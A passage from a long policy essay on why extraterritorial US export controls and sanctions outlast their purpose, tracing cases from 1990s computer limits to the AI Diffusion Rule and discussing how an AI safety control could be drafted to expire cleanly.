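| September 2016 | 12.5 WT | 12.5 WT |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months on average. More than half of those doublings came in the last two years.

Ordinary computers were getting faster, so a fixed performance limit applied to more products each year. In 1999 even a desktop computer, Apple's Power Mac G4, was fast enough to come under the rules for some countries. A fixed limit therefore gives exporters a reason to keep asking for a higher one. The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP in the November 2026 rule on remote access will go out of date in the same way unless BIS raises it.

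Buyers could also avoid the limit by linking smaller machines. Under the limit of August 2000, a Chinese laboratory could have bought ten computers of 20,000 MTOPS each without a licence, but would have needed a licence for a single machine of 200,000 MTOPS. Linked machines are less efficient than a single large one for some calculations but good enough for many. GAO concluded in December 2000 that clustering had made the controls ineffective, and called MTOPS an "outdated and invalid" measure. BIS's 2026 rule is meant to avoid this problem by adding up the chips in linked data centres.

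Congress resisted the loosening for a while. According to *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, a summary of a GAO report, exporters sold several powerful computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user in 1997. The 1996 policy had left it to exporters to determine whether a buyer was military. In response, Congress used the defence act for 1998 to require sellers to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If an agency objected within ten days, the seller had to apply for a licence. To raise that level, the president had to send Congress a report explaining why and then wait 180 days, which Congress later cut to 60.

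The waiting period delayed the new limits but did not stop them. *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of the Commerce Department's report on export controls, records that the wait kept the changes announced in August 2000 from taking full effect until the following fiscal year. By then President Clinton had announced, or was about to announce, the next increase in the limits.

GAO criticised the reasons that successive administrations gave for raising the limits. *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 decision rested on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its claim that such computers were uncontrollable and did not assess how countries of concern could use them militarily. In 2002 the Bush administration argued that foreign manufacturers would soon sell machines with 32 Intel processors, and GAO replied that the administration had relied too heavily on evidence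 from industry associations, according to IT World Canada. These criticisms are consistent with GAO's view that the controls did not work, because an administration can be right that a limit is useless and still fail to consider whether something else should replace it.

In 2003 the government stopped requiring licences for computers up to 190,000 MTOPS, except for exports to embargoed and sanctioned countries, as BIS announced in its *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to replace MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance". BIS adopted the new measure in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

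The new formula multiplies each processor's peak speed at 64-bit arithmetic by 0.9 for vector processors (which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers) or 0.3 for other processors, then adds up the results. A computer with 200 non-vector processors, each capable of 10 billion operations a second, has a raw speed of 2 teraflops (2 trillion operations a second) and scores 0.6 WT, below the 2006 limit. A vector machine of the same raw speed scores 1.8 WT and needed a licence for tier 3. The formula suits weather forecasting and weapons simulation, which need 64-bit numbers. AI chips work mostly on shorter numbers, so in 2022 BIS wrote a different measure for them.

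Most of the licence requirements ended, but the regulatory structure remained. Fast computers are still on the control list, and the United States still claims jurisdiction over re-exports of American machines. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) records that the president still had to report to Congress under the 1998 act when BIS raised the limit in 2016. In October 2022 BIS imposed new controls on supercomputers in China, including on foreign-made parts for them, without needing a new statute.

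### Encryption

Until 1996 US export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. The government then moved control of commercial products to the Commerce Department, but companies still generally needed a licence to export products with keys longer than 40 bits. American software companies therefore sold weaker versions abroad while foreign competitors offered strong encryption. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in January 1997 a Berkeley student found one in three and a half hours by searching with a network of university computers.

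The software industry lobbied hard, and several members of Congress introduced bills to relax the controls on encryption exports. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the restrictions on publishing encryption source code violated the right to free speech, although the full court later agreed to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review.

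Encryption remains on the control list, with a licence exception and reporting duties for many products. The encryption entries can now also cover AI chips and servers that include encryption. According to Morrison Foerster, the remote-access rule of November 2026 explicitly covers such items.

### Syria and the Caesar Act

The Caesar Syria Civilian Protection Act of 2019 threatened foreigners with sanctions if they knowingly gave significant support to the Syrian government. It took effect in June 2020 and, like the Iran sanctions, discouraged companies with no connection to the United States from doing business in Syria. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, fled to Russia in December 2024.

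President Trump announced in May 2025 that he would lift the sanctions on Syria. In June he ended those that rested on executive orders alone, but he could only suspend the Caesar Act, for 180 days at a time. A Gulf company that wanted to build a Syrian power station and recover its costs over 20 years would have had to rely on about 40 successive waivers. Investors who went to Iran in 2016 had also relied on successive waivers.

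Congress removed that problem by repealing the Caesar Act (Curtis 2025) in the defence act for 2026, which the president signed on 18 December 2025. Jewish Insider reported that some legislators had wanted to keep the Caesar Act and make relief depend on the new government's conduct. The final text asks the president to report regularly on that conduct, but the sanctions do not return if the reports are unfavourable. The Syrian Emergency Task Force, which had campaigned for repeal, welcomed the absence of "snapback" provisions.

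Other measures outlasted the repeal of the Caesar Act. When the repeal passed, Syria was still on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, where it had been since 1979, and Assad and his associates remained under sanctions. Just Security's *Caesar Act Repeal and the Syria Sanctions Removal Report Card* therefore calls the repeal a significant step towards full removal of sanctions. Congress would have to vote again to pass a similar law, whereas a president can restore waived sanctions by letting the waiver expire.

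The repeal was easier than a similar one for Iran would have been, because the government that Congress wanted to punish was no longer in power. Congress is usually slower. The same defence act repealed the authorisations for the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, both of which had been in force for more than twenty years.

### Compute rules that never left the draft stage

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would have affected businesses abroad, because the cloud companies would also have been responsible for their foreign resellers' checks. If an Indonesian company resold Amazon's computing services to businesses in Jakarta, Amazon would have had to ensure that the reseller checked its customers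 to American standards, or stop supplying it.

The second draft, of September 2024, would have required companies to report large training runs and computing clusters to BIS every quarter. It covered training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 Nvidia H100s. The draft applied mainly to American companies, including their foreign branches, so it was much less extraterritorial than the chip controls. BIS had already collected answers to a similar mandatory survey from the main AI developers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, and the draft would have made such reporting routine.

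The i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, joined other associations in asking the Commerce Department to reconsider the cloud draft. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, the think tank researcher Omaar (2024) objected to the reporting draft's use of computing thresholds. But the change of president probably mattered more than these objections. The reporting draft was based on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on taking office in January 2025.

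The Commerce Department has apparently neither finalised the two drafts nor formally withdrawn them. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists both as proposals. Neither appears in the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the department's 2025 plans, which covers planned, completed and withdrawn rules but is selective. The cloud draft still has part of its legal basis, because no president appears to have revoked the order it mainly relied on, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021.

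A proposed rule binds nobody, so neither draft left companies with any duties. The AI Diffusion Rule is importantly different because BIS issued it as an interim final rule. The draft that BIS withdrew from White House review in March 2026 also left nothing in the regulations. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), it would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, similar to a requirement that the Diffusion Rule had already put in the regulations.

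The cloud draft was meant to find out who is renting American computing power. That aim returned in the January 2026 conditions for selling chips to China and in the November 2026 remote-access rule. The November rule reaches further abroad than the draft, which bound American providers and, through them, their resellers. The rule also applies to a Malaysian operator that has no contract with any American cloud company.

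### Why these controls went

Allied resistance alone cannot explain why the United States withdrew the pipeline controls in 1982, since the same allies resisted over Iran in 2018 and failed. In 1982 the goods were in European factories, and governments could order companies to ship them. The United States could punish those companies only by withholding oil and gas technology, which also hurt the American firms that supplied it. In 2018 European governments could forbid banks to leave Iran but could not give them another source of dollars.

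Companies that use AI chips are more like those banks, because no European government could replace their supply from Nvidia. The Netherlands is in a stronger position because the American chip industry depends on ASML's machines. If the Dutch government ordered ASML to fill a Chinese order that Washington had forbidden, the United States would struggle to punish ASML without harming its own chip supply. But ASML also depends on American parts, and the Dutch government has so far preferred to adopt its own controls.

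Organised exporters did more than foreign governments to loosen the computer and encryption controls. They wanted to sell without asking permission, and once they could do so for most products, they had little reason to object to the remaining jurisdiction. The companies that fought the AI Diffusion Rule got a similar result.

Congress repealed the Caesar Act, which the president could only waive. But in 1997 it made the computer limits harder to raise, and it never repealed the Iran sanctions that President Obama had waived. A legislature can remove a law more completely than an agency can, but only if most of its members no longer support the law.

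The pipeline controls are the only one of these cases in which a scheme failed and the government then gave up its jurisdiction over foreign-made goods. They are the best counterexample to the idea that such rules always stay in force. But they lasted less than five months, so no later programme had come to depend on them. By contrast, when BIS formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, the rule's replacement depended on the wider jurisdiction.

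## Why is adding such a rule easier than removing it?

The Commerce Department took eighteen months to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule after announcing that it would. BIS could change its regulations quickly, since in that time it issued and suspended the Affiliates Rule and eased its licensing policy for some AI chips going to China. Part of the delay came from the government's agenda, quoted by Chemical Facility Security News, which combined the repeal with a new and simpler framework. The old text had to stay until officials agreed on its replacement, while an agency adding a rule does not have to settle on a replacement first.

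Lawyers, political scientists and economists have more general explanations of why rules outlast their purpose, and the history of American export controls and sanctions supports some much better than others.

### Expiry dates

For most of its history, the American power to control exports had an expiry date. In 1940 Congress let the president restrict exports of military equipment, and in 1942 it added civilian goods. After the war Congress set out to end its emergency controls but kept this one because foreign demand for scarce American goods was pushing up prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The Export Control Act of 1949 added foreign policy and national security as reasons for controlling exports. The act was due to expire in 1951, but Congress kept renewing it, almost unchanged, for nearly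 twenty years.

Later Congresses let the power lapse several times. In 1976 President Ford kept the regulations in force by invoking the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Later presidents did the same under its 1977 successor, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Apart from one ten-month renewal, the regulations rested on emergency powers from 1994 to 2018.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) ended this arrangement. It has no expiry date and keeps all the existing regulations in force until BIS changes them. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) of 1959 therefore passed into the new system without anyone having to defend it.

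Since the regulations survived every lapse, ECRA's permanence can't be the main reason they persist. It more likely gives Congress fewer occasions to reconsider them. When Congress replaced the 1949 act in 1969, it loosened what had been close to an embargo on Communist countries and required the government to report its reasons for controlling goods that buyers could get elsewhere. In 1977 it declared that a country's Communist status should no longer determine how the controls applied to it.

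An expiry date does not always make lawmakers reconsider a law, though. The Caesar Act's sanctions on Syria were due to expire in December 2024. Congress extended them to 2029 in a defence bill that President Biden signed on 23 December, two weeks after Bashar al-Assad fled the country.

### Rules without notice

Most federal agencies must publish a draft rule, invite comments and answer the important ones, and they normally have to go through the same steps to repeal it. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), a section of ECRA, exempts BIS from these requirements. The government only has to tell two congressional committees about a proposed amendment beforehand and explain its purpose. The older statute had a similar exemption, but the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* also stated Congress's intent that the public be able to comment on new controls before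 they took effect, where practicable. ECRA has no such provision.

This exemption applies equally to adding and removing rules, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can legally repeal a rule more easily than almost any other agency. The exemption is a popular explanation for the growth of export controls, and it does explain how BIS could act within a day of the invasion of Ukraine. But BIS also cited it when extending the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. BIS eased its policy on AI chips for China in a similar way, by publishing a final rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), without proposing a draft first.

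The exemption makes removal harder for everyone outside the government. Under the ordinary law on agency procedure, anyone can petition an agency to repeal a rule, and a court can order an agency to take action it has unlawfully withheld. Neither provision applies to BIS's export controls. A Malaysian cloud company that thinks a rule no longer serves a purpose can write to BIS, but BIS has no duty under that law to consider the request.

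In January 2025, President Trump also ordered agencies to identify at least ten rules to repeal for each new one they issued. The order exempts regulations on national security, so it put little pressure on BIS.

Congress could have removed the AI Diffusion Rule quickly under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel a recent rule by simple majorities if the president signs. The agency may not then issue substantially the same rule again. In 2025 Congress cancelled more than a dozen Biden-era rules this way, but not this one. A resolution would have deleted the whole rule, including the worldwide jurisdiction that the new administration later kept, and would have cast doubt on any attempt to restore that jurisdiction. It is not clear that anyone in the administration had considered this in early 2025.

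### Going to court

ECRA also excludes the usual right to have a court review an agency's rules. A company can challenge a penalty, but only after it breaks the rule and BIS punishes it. Seagate settled the case over its sales to Huawei.

A company that wants to challenge the rule without first breaking it can claim that BIS acted *ultra vires*, meaning outside the powers Congress gave it. The company must show that BIS plainly exceeded those powers and violated a clear and mandatory prohibition. The delivery company FedEx made such a claim in 2022, arguing that BIS could not hold it liable for parcels whose contents it knew nothing about. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against FedEx and likened these claims to a "Hail Mary" pass, a desperate long throw in American football.

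The closest precedent for a challenge to the FDPR comes from the same court in the same year. BIS had put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on the Entity List over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. The company argued that ECRA allows listings only for threats such as weapons and terrorism. The court refused to suspend the listing while the case continued, because ECRA also lets the Commerce Department take "any other action" needed to carry out the act. The ruling was preliminary and concerned human rights, so another court could find that it doesn't apply to the FDPR.

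No court appears to have decided whether the FDPR exceeds ECRA, but challengers would have a serious argument. ECRA covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" but doesn't state that a Taiwanese chip becomes such an item because of the machine that made it. American courts prefer to read statutes consistently with international law, which generally requires a real link between a state and what it regulates. The United States also traded the Affiliates Rule for Chinese concessions on rare earths, which weakens the claim that national security required the rule.

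The government would probably have the stronger argument. ECRA expressly applies to re-exports by foreigners. An FDPR had existed for almost sixty years when Congress passed ECRA, and Congress kept that rule in force. In 2024 Congress wrote an FDPR for Iran into statute, which suggests it accepts this kind of rule. Courts are also reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security.

Foreign governments have no better options. In 1985 the United States withdrew from the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. It has also blocked appointments to the appeals body of the World Trade Organization, so a government that loses a case there can block the ruling by appealing, because the appeals body has no judges to hear it.

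The jurisdiction left over from the AI Diffusion Rule is probably the hardest part to challenge. To sue in an American court, the Mexican university in the earlier example would have to show an injury, and it has none as long as it needs no licence.

Still, weak judicial review explains only part of the difference. It matters when a company wants a rule removed and the government refuses. In 1982, Dresser Industries, the parent of Dresser France, asked a federal court to halt the penalties over the Siberian pipeline and lost, but President Reagan withdrew the controls that November.

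### Who gains from repeal?

Keeping an unused rule takes an agency very little work. In 2019 only 0.4% of American exports by value needed an export licence, according to the Congressional Research Service, and BIS denied about 1% of the applications it reviewed for goods. Officials never review most of the transactions over which BIS claims authority. BIS would save almost no staff time by giving up its authority over the Mexican university's chip.

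Officials also take a political risk when they repeal a rule. If chips reach the Chinese army after they remove a control, legislators will blame them, whereas companies bear the cost of an unnecessary control, mostly without complaint. The pressure comes from both parties. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked GAO whether the announcement that BIS would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, according to Pillsbury. At about the same time, four Republican committee chairmen in the House urged the Commerce Department to open new investigations, according to Squire Patton Boggs. BIS finally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, amid predictions of intense congressional oversight, according to Morrison Foerster. The same document tightened the controls on China, which made the repeal much harder to attack as a concession.

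An unused rule may also be useful in negotiations. Miller & Chevalier (2026), reviewing BIS's work from January 2025 to June 2026, see export controls increasingly used as a tool of foreign policy more than of national security. Jenner & Block expected new chip restrictions to give Washington leverage in trade talks. Such leverage is a good explanation of why BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule without repealing it, but it doesn't explain well what happened to the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had told every possible counterpart that it would drop that rule, so it had little left to trade.

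### When Congress takes over

Congress sometimes turns a measure that one president could revoke into a law that only Congress can repeal. President Kennedy imposed the full trade embargo on Cuba by proclamation in 1962. In February 1996 Cuban fighter jets shot down two small civilian planes belonging to a Miami exile group, and within weeks Congress passed the Helms-Burton Act, which wrote the embargo into law. President Obama restored diplomatic relations in 2015, but he could not end the embargo without Congress.

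Congress did the same with Russia in 2017, because many members feared that President Trump would lift his predecessor's sanctions. It wrote six of Obama's executive orders into law and gave itself the right to review any significant relaxation. The vote was 419 to 3 in the House and 98 to 2 in the Senate.

President Obama could waive the Iran sanctions statutes but not repeal them. The AI chip controls are still mostly regulations, which BIS can change by itself. If Congress puts some of them into its annual defence bill, as it was considering in early December 2026, a future administration would need Congress's votes to drop them.

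### Habits that companies keep

A company that has hired compliance staff, bought screening software and written export clauses into its contracts has little reason to get rid of them when a rule ends. It must keep some of them, because exporters have to keep records for five years and BIS can normally still penalise a breach from before the repeal. A distributor who sold chips illegally in 2026 therefore risks a penalty until about 2031, even if BIS repeals the rule in 2027.

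The AI Diffusion Rule is a poor test of how long compliance habits last, because companies' duties increased when it was withdrawn, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. Large banks stayed out of Iran after 2016, but they still had other sanctions to fear. No study seems to have followed companies after a duty ended completely.

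Private habits can prolong a rule's effects, but they don't explain why its text stays in the regulations. American computer makers spent heavily on export compliance in the 1990s and lobbied hard for higher limits. But companies may defend a rule if it hurts their competitors more than it hurts them. The November 2026 chip rule could create such supporters, because American cloud companies need no licence to put chips in Malaysia, while their Malaysian competitors need one.

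### What research on persistence has found

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grows in emergencies and then shrinks, but not back to its old size. He relied on case studies, mainly the two world wars and the Depression, and thought the lasting change was in what people accept the government may do. Federal spending fits his argument only loosely, since it rose from about 10% of national income in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, then fell to about 11% by 1948. Much of the later growth was due to the Cold War, which was a new threat.

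Higgs's argument fits legal powers better than individual rules. The power over exports began in 1940 as a defence measure. Congress kept it because of inflation, then used it against the Soviet Union, and officials now use its successor to control AI chips. The Trading with the Enemy Act, passed during the First World War, let President Roosevelt close the banks in 1933 and President Ford keep the export rules in force in 1976. But a crisis does not always leave a lasting rule. The pipeline controls followed the declaration of martial law in Poland and ended within a year. The AI Diffusion Rule did not come out of an emergency.

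The political scientist Paul Pierson described a more general mechanism in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). Once people have set up an institution and learned to work with it, and others have adjusted to it, each further step in the same direction is easier than changing course. The FDPR after 2020 fits this well. BIS had a text to copy, foundries had learned to comply with it, and the remote-access control of 2026 depended on the jurisdiction that the AI Diffusion Rule had created. The weakness of Pierson's account is that it's hard to prove wrong. When a rule disappears, as the limits on computer exports mostly did, one can always reply that the returns were not increasing.

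Zach Freitas-Groff, then at Stanford University, studied more than 800 state policies put to close referendums in the United States since 1900 (discussed in Cowen 2023, *Persistence in policy*). Freitas-Groff compared proposals that voters narrowly approved with ones they narrowly rejected, in both cases by no more than 2.5 percentage points. The result of such a close vote is nearly random, so the two groups should be alike in other respects. A century later, just under 80% of the approved policies were in force, compared with just under 40% of the rejected ones, which later votes or laws had enacted.

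Freitas-Groff argues that policies last because people stop paying attention once a vote is over. The policies did not win over new supporters, and the important ones lasted about as long as the trivial ones. Policies that attracted more news coverage before the vote were less likely to last. In Congress, where members can negotiate over the details, measures that narrowly failed often passed later in a weaker form. The AI Diffusion Rule fits this pattern, since the widely debated caps and country tiers are gone but the worldwide jurisdiction that few people noticed remains. However, BIS can amend its rules whenever it likes, whereas voters cannot quietly amend a referendum, so the 80% figure doesn't apply to export controls.

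*Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions* (Fiona McGillivray and Allan Stam, 2004) used 47 episodes to estimate how the chance that sanctions end changes from year to year. A change of leader made an end to sanctions much more likely in non-democratic states but made no detectable difference in democracies. Syria and Iran fit this pattern. Congress repealed the Caesar Act a year after Assad fell, while nearly all US sanctions on Iran outlasted the change of US president in 2021. With only 47 episodes, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect in democracies.

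### Would the rules have been there anyway?

Perhaps nothing has held back removal, although all these mechanisms assume that something has. BIS justifies the November 2026 rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad to get around existing restrictions, which was already a problem before the AI Diffusion Rule. If that problem continued, or if the new officials agreed with the old rule, these mechanisms are not needed to explain why it survived.

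Some cases separate these possibilities better than others. The table includes one older law, the Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974, which denied normal tariff rates to Communist countries that restricted emigration. Congress passed it mainly to help Soviet Jews who wanted to leave. It was not extraterritorial, but it shows what can happen to a measure once its target is gone.

| Case | Did the threat continue? | Did the president want to keep the rule? | What happened to the text |
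|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei rule, since 2020 | Yes | Yes | Stayed and grew |
| Iran statutes, 2016 to 2018 | In part | No, until 2017 | Stayed |
| Pipeline controls, late 1982 | Yes | No | Removed |
| AI Diffusion Rule, since May 2025 | Yes | Only in part | Stayed for eighteen months, then mostly removed |
| Caesar Act, after Assad fled | Mostly not | No, from May 2025 | Repealed after a year |
| Jackson-Vanik for Russia, after 1991 | No | No | Stayed for 21 years |

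The Huawei rule and the Iran statutes are poor evidence that such rules persist through inertia, because two administrations wanted to keep the Huawei rule and most of Congress wanted to keep the Iran statutes.

Jackson-Vanik is the clearest case of a law staying in force after the reason for it was gone. Russia let its citizens leave, and in 1994 President Clinton found that it fully complied. Members of Congress kept the law partly for leverage in trade disputes unrelated to emigration, including one over American chicken. Its supporters agreed to lift it for Russia only in December 2012, when the same act created new sanctions on Russian officials, named after Sergei Magnitsky, a lawyer who had died in a Moscow prison.

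The best-known cases are also a biased sample. People know about Huawei, Cuba and Iran partly because those measures lasted, and law firms write few client alerts about controls that have gone. Miller & Chevalier mention in passing that BIS relaxed some export controls on Syria while the AI Diffusion Rule was getting most of the attention. Freitas-Groff avoided this problem by starting from the votes, including those that failed. A comparable study of export controls would follow every extraterritorial rule from the day BIS issued it until its repeal. Nobody seems to have done this, although the Federal Register has published every BIS amendment and would supply most of the data.

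## How could an AI safety control be built so that it can be undone?

A government can write an AI control that leaves no powers behind when it ends, but this takes extra work and may weaken the control. The effort makes sense only if leftover powers do harm, and people who want governments to restrain dangerous AI disagree about whether they do.

### Do leftover powers make AI safer?

Barnett urges keeping open the option of restraining AI development, and a rule that already covers foreign-made chips is one way to do that. If officials learned that a company was about to train a dangerous model, they could add a licence requirement at once, without first claiming authority over the chips.

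The US government has used old powers for AI safety before. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to direct factories during the Korean War, and has renewed it dozens of times. In October 2023 President Biden used it to require developers of the largest AI models to report their training runs and safety tests. Congress might have taken years to pass a new law for this, or never passed one.

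Some people also see little conflict between safety and rivalry with China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that export controls were what stopped China from getting the millions of chips it would need to match the United States. Supporters of the controls often add that a country with a secure lead can afford to slow down for safety.

Even Sastry, Heim and colleagues, who argued for governing compute, warned that badly scoped controls could invade privacy and concentrate power. They recommended leaving small-scale computing alone and regularly reviewing which chips the controls cover.

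Critics also fear that a safety power will gradually become a tool of trade rivalry. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill that would give Congress a say over chip sales to China, is good evidence for this. It would require the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" on how to "win the artificial intelligence race". The strategy would have to cover six topics, including Chinese chip production and military uses of AI, but not accidents or models that escape human control. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the plan to add this and two other bills to the annual defence act as a new escalation in the technology rivalry. Chinese officials who see chip controls as a way to beat China in a technology race probably have less reason to discuss joint limits on AI training.

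Suppliers may also design out American technology, as satellite makers tried to do. In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites under its arms export rules, and the European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded with a satellite that it advertised as free of controlled American parts. China launched several of them. But in 2013 the American component maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million for export violations, and the satellites turned out to have contained its controlled parts. The FDPR gives companies a reason to try too, but it is even harder to avoid, because a chip factory would have to replace its American machines as well as any American parts, and few can do that soon.

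A government can claim jurisdiction and impose a licence requirement in the same document, as BIS did within a day of the invasion of Ukraine. This weakens the argument for keeping a rule in force as a ready tool. A safety agency could let the rule end but keep its statute and an up-to-date draft.

### Dates and thresholds

An expiry date ends a rule unless somebody renews it, so those who want to keep the rule have to act. The date does less if an agency can renew the rule itself. BIS extended its stay of the Affiliates Rule with a short notice, and an agency could renew a control just as easily. Renewal through a legislature is harder, so it tests whether the rule still has support, but it also lets a few legislators block a rule that most of them want.

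This happened to a US safety programme in July 2023. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which required plants to guard dangerous chemicals, were about to expire, and the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend them. Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme lapsed. The government lost its authority to inspect the plants and stopped checking plant workers against its terrorism watchlist.

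The European Union has a similar problem with its economic sanctions on Russia, which expire unless all member states agree to renew them every six months. Hungary has used these votes to bargain. In December 2025 the EU moved its freeze on Russian central bank assets to a legal basis that needs no six-monthly vote, largely to avoid this risk. A drafter could keep the expiry date but provide that, if the legislature hasn't voted in time, the rule continues once, for perhaps six months, and then ends.

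Thresholds are also difficult because faster hardware is a reason to raise them, as officials did for computer exports in the 1990s. But better algorithms are a reason to lower them, since chips too weak to be dangerous in 2026 may be dangerous in 2028.

Suppose a limit doubles every two years to keep up with hardware, while the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the slow end of the range Barnett cites. After two years, one chip just below the new limit does work that would have taken eighteen chips just below the original limit at the start. Automatic adjustment would therefore protect exporters but reduce safety.

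A law could instead let officials change its compute threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can amend that figure. California's 2025 law on advanced AI uses 10^26, but the state agency that reviews the definition can only recommend changes for the legislature to pass. Officials may also leave a threshold unchanged because nobody requires them to review it. A drafter could make the threshold lapse each year unless the agency publishes reasons for keeping it, although the agency might repeat the same reasons every year.

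### Jurisdiction, and what a repeal puts back

BIS was able to drop the AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirement but keep its worldwide jurisdiction because the two were in separate parts of the regulations. A drafter can join them by putting the countries and end uses that need a licence in a single list and using that list to define the FDPR's destination scope. If officials then take Mexico off the list, a Korean chip sold to a Mexican university leaves US jurisdiction the same day.

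BIS has written similar rules before, in its 2023 clause on companies with Chinese parents and in the lithography provision that gives up some jurisdiction once an ally adopts its own control. This method would weaken enforcement only slightly. If the Mexican university resold the chip to China, the resale would still need a licence, because China would be on the list. American investigators would have a weaker claim to the records of the first sale, from Taiwan to Mexico, which might slow them in tracing a smuggling ring. The method would keep jurisdiction from outlasting a failed control, but it can't stop officials from adding countries to the list.

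A clean repeal also has to restore whatever the scheme replaced. In American law, if Congress repeals an act that had itself repealed an older act, the older one does not come back unless Congress says so. With regulations, the drafters of the repeal have to find and rewrite the old text, and they can miss something. By 2026, for example, the duty on Chinese-owned companies abroad existed only in the text of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

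One solution is to write a clause that restores the earlier wording when the scheme ends, as BIS did when it stayed the Affiliates Rule. This works well for a year or so, but after that the old wording may be obsolete, and restoring it would undo every later correction. It is safer to keep the old text and put the new scheme in a separate section, with a sentence giving it priority while it lasts. When that section is removed, the older duties apply again, with all the amendments BIS has made to them in the meantime.

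### Review by legislatures and courts

FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, endorses the AI OVERWATCH Act because the bill would copy the procedure Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The Commerce Department would send Congress each proposed chip licence, and Congress would have 30 days to block it by joint resolution.

The president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both houses. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. In 2019 it passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and President Trump vetoed them. The procedure mainly makes officials think about how a sale will look. The bill would put that pressure only on sales, because it creates no similar vote on new controls. A legislature that wanted to review a control evenly would vote on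 whether to continue it, as well as on exceptions to it.

Courts can end a measure that the government wants to keep. In January 2021 the US Defense Department put the phone maker Xiaomi on a list of companies it linked to the Chinese military, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. Xiaomi sued, a federal judge blocked the listing in March, and the department dropped it in May. That list was open to ordinary judicial review, but Congress has exempted BIS's export rules from such review.

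Winning in court may still change little. In April 2024 the EU's General Court annulled the original sanctions listings of two Russian businessmen, Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven, because the evidence was insufficient. Both stayed under sanctions because EU governments had already relisted them in later decisions. Judges also tend to defer to governments on national security, and would probably do the same on AI safety. A more modest right might achieve more. Any affected company, foreign or domestic, could ask the agency to end a rule and would be entitled to a reasoned answer within six months. A court would then only have to decide whether the agency had answered.

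### Leaving an agreement

Governments that adopt a control together can agree in advance how it ends. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a state leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was resuming the withdrawal and that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A notice period gives the other parties time to respond, but the drafters have to specify whether it restarts when a state suspends its withdrawal and later resumes it.

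New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed a single extension of up to five years. The two presidents used it in 2021, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

Agreements can also include a clause for restoring controls. The snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal could still be used seven years after the United States left the deal. A clause that lapsed as soon as a major party withdrew would avoid this, but a party could then disable the clause by withdrawing. If the clause instead lapsed a fixed period after withdrawal, such as a year, the remaining parties would have time to decide whether the deal was worth saving.

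### Winding down

Companies need time to adjust both when a control begins and when it ends. At the start they have to finish or cancel contracts, but a long grace period lets a buyer stock up. Huawei reportedly chartered a cargo plane to fetch its last chips from Taiwan before its grace period ended in September 2020.

Rules for winding down a control get less attention. When the United States revoked most of its sanctions on Sudan in October 2017, the Treasury said it could still pursue violations from before that date, as BIS normally can after a repeal. This is fair to companies that obeyed, but it keeps lawyers and banks cautious for years. A general amnesty would reward the companies that broke the rule. A better compromise would be to pursue only companies that deceived the authorities, end the duty to keep records after a year or two, and publish a plain statement of what companies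 may now do.

The statement should also go to foreign governments. In the earlier example, Norland's neighbour Sudria could then take the Norlandic rule off its list of foreign laws that companies must not obey.

### Two drafts of the same control

Suppose Norland wants to require a licence worldwide for AI chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 20,000 or more, starting in January 2027. Sudrian factories make many of these chips with Norlandic software. An existing Norlandic rule requires a licence for sales to companies from a rival country, Westmark, including their subsidiaries abroad.

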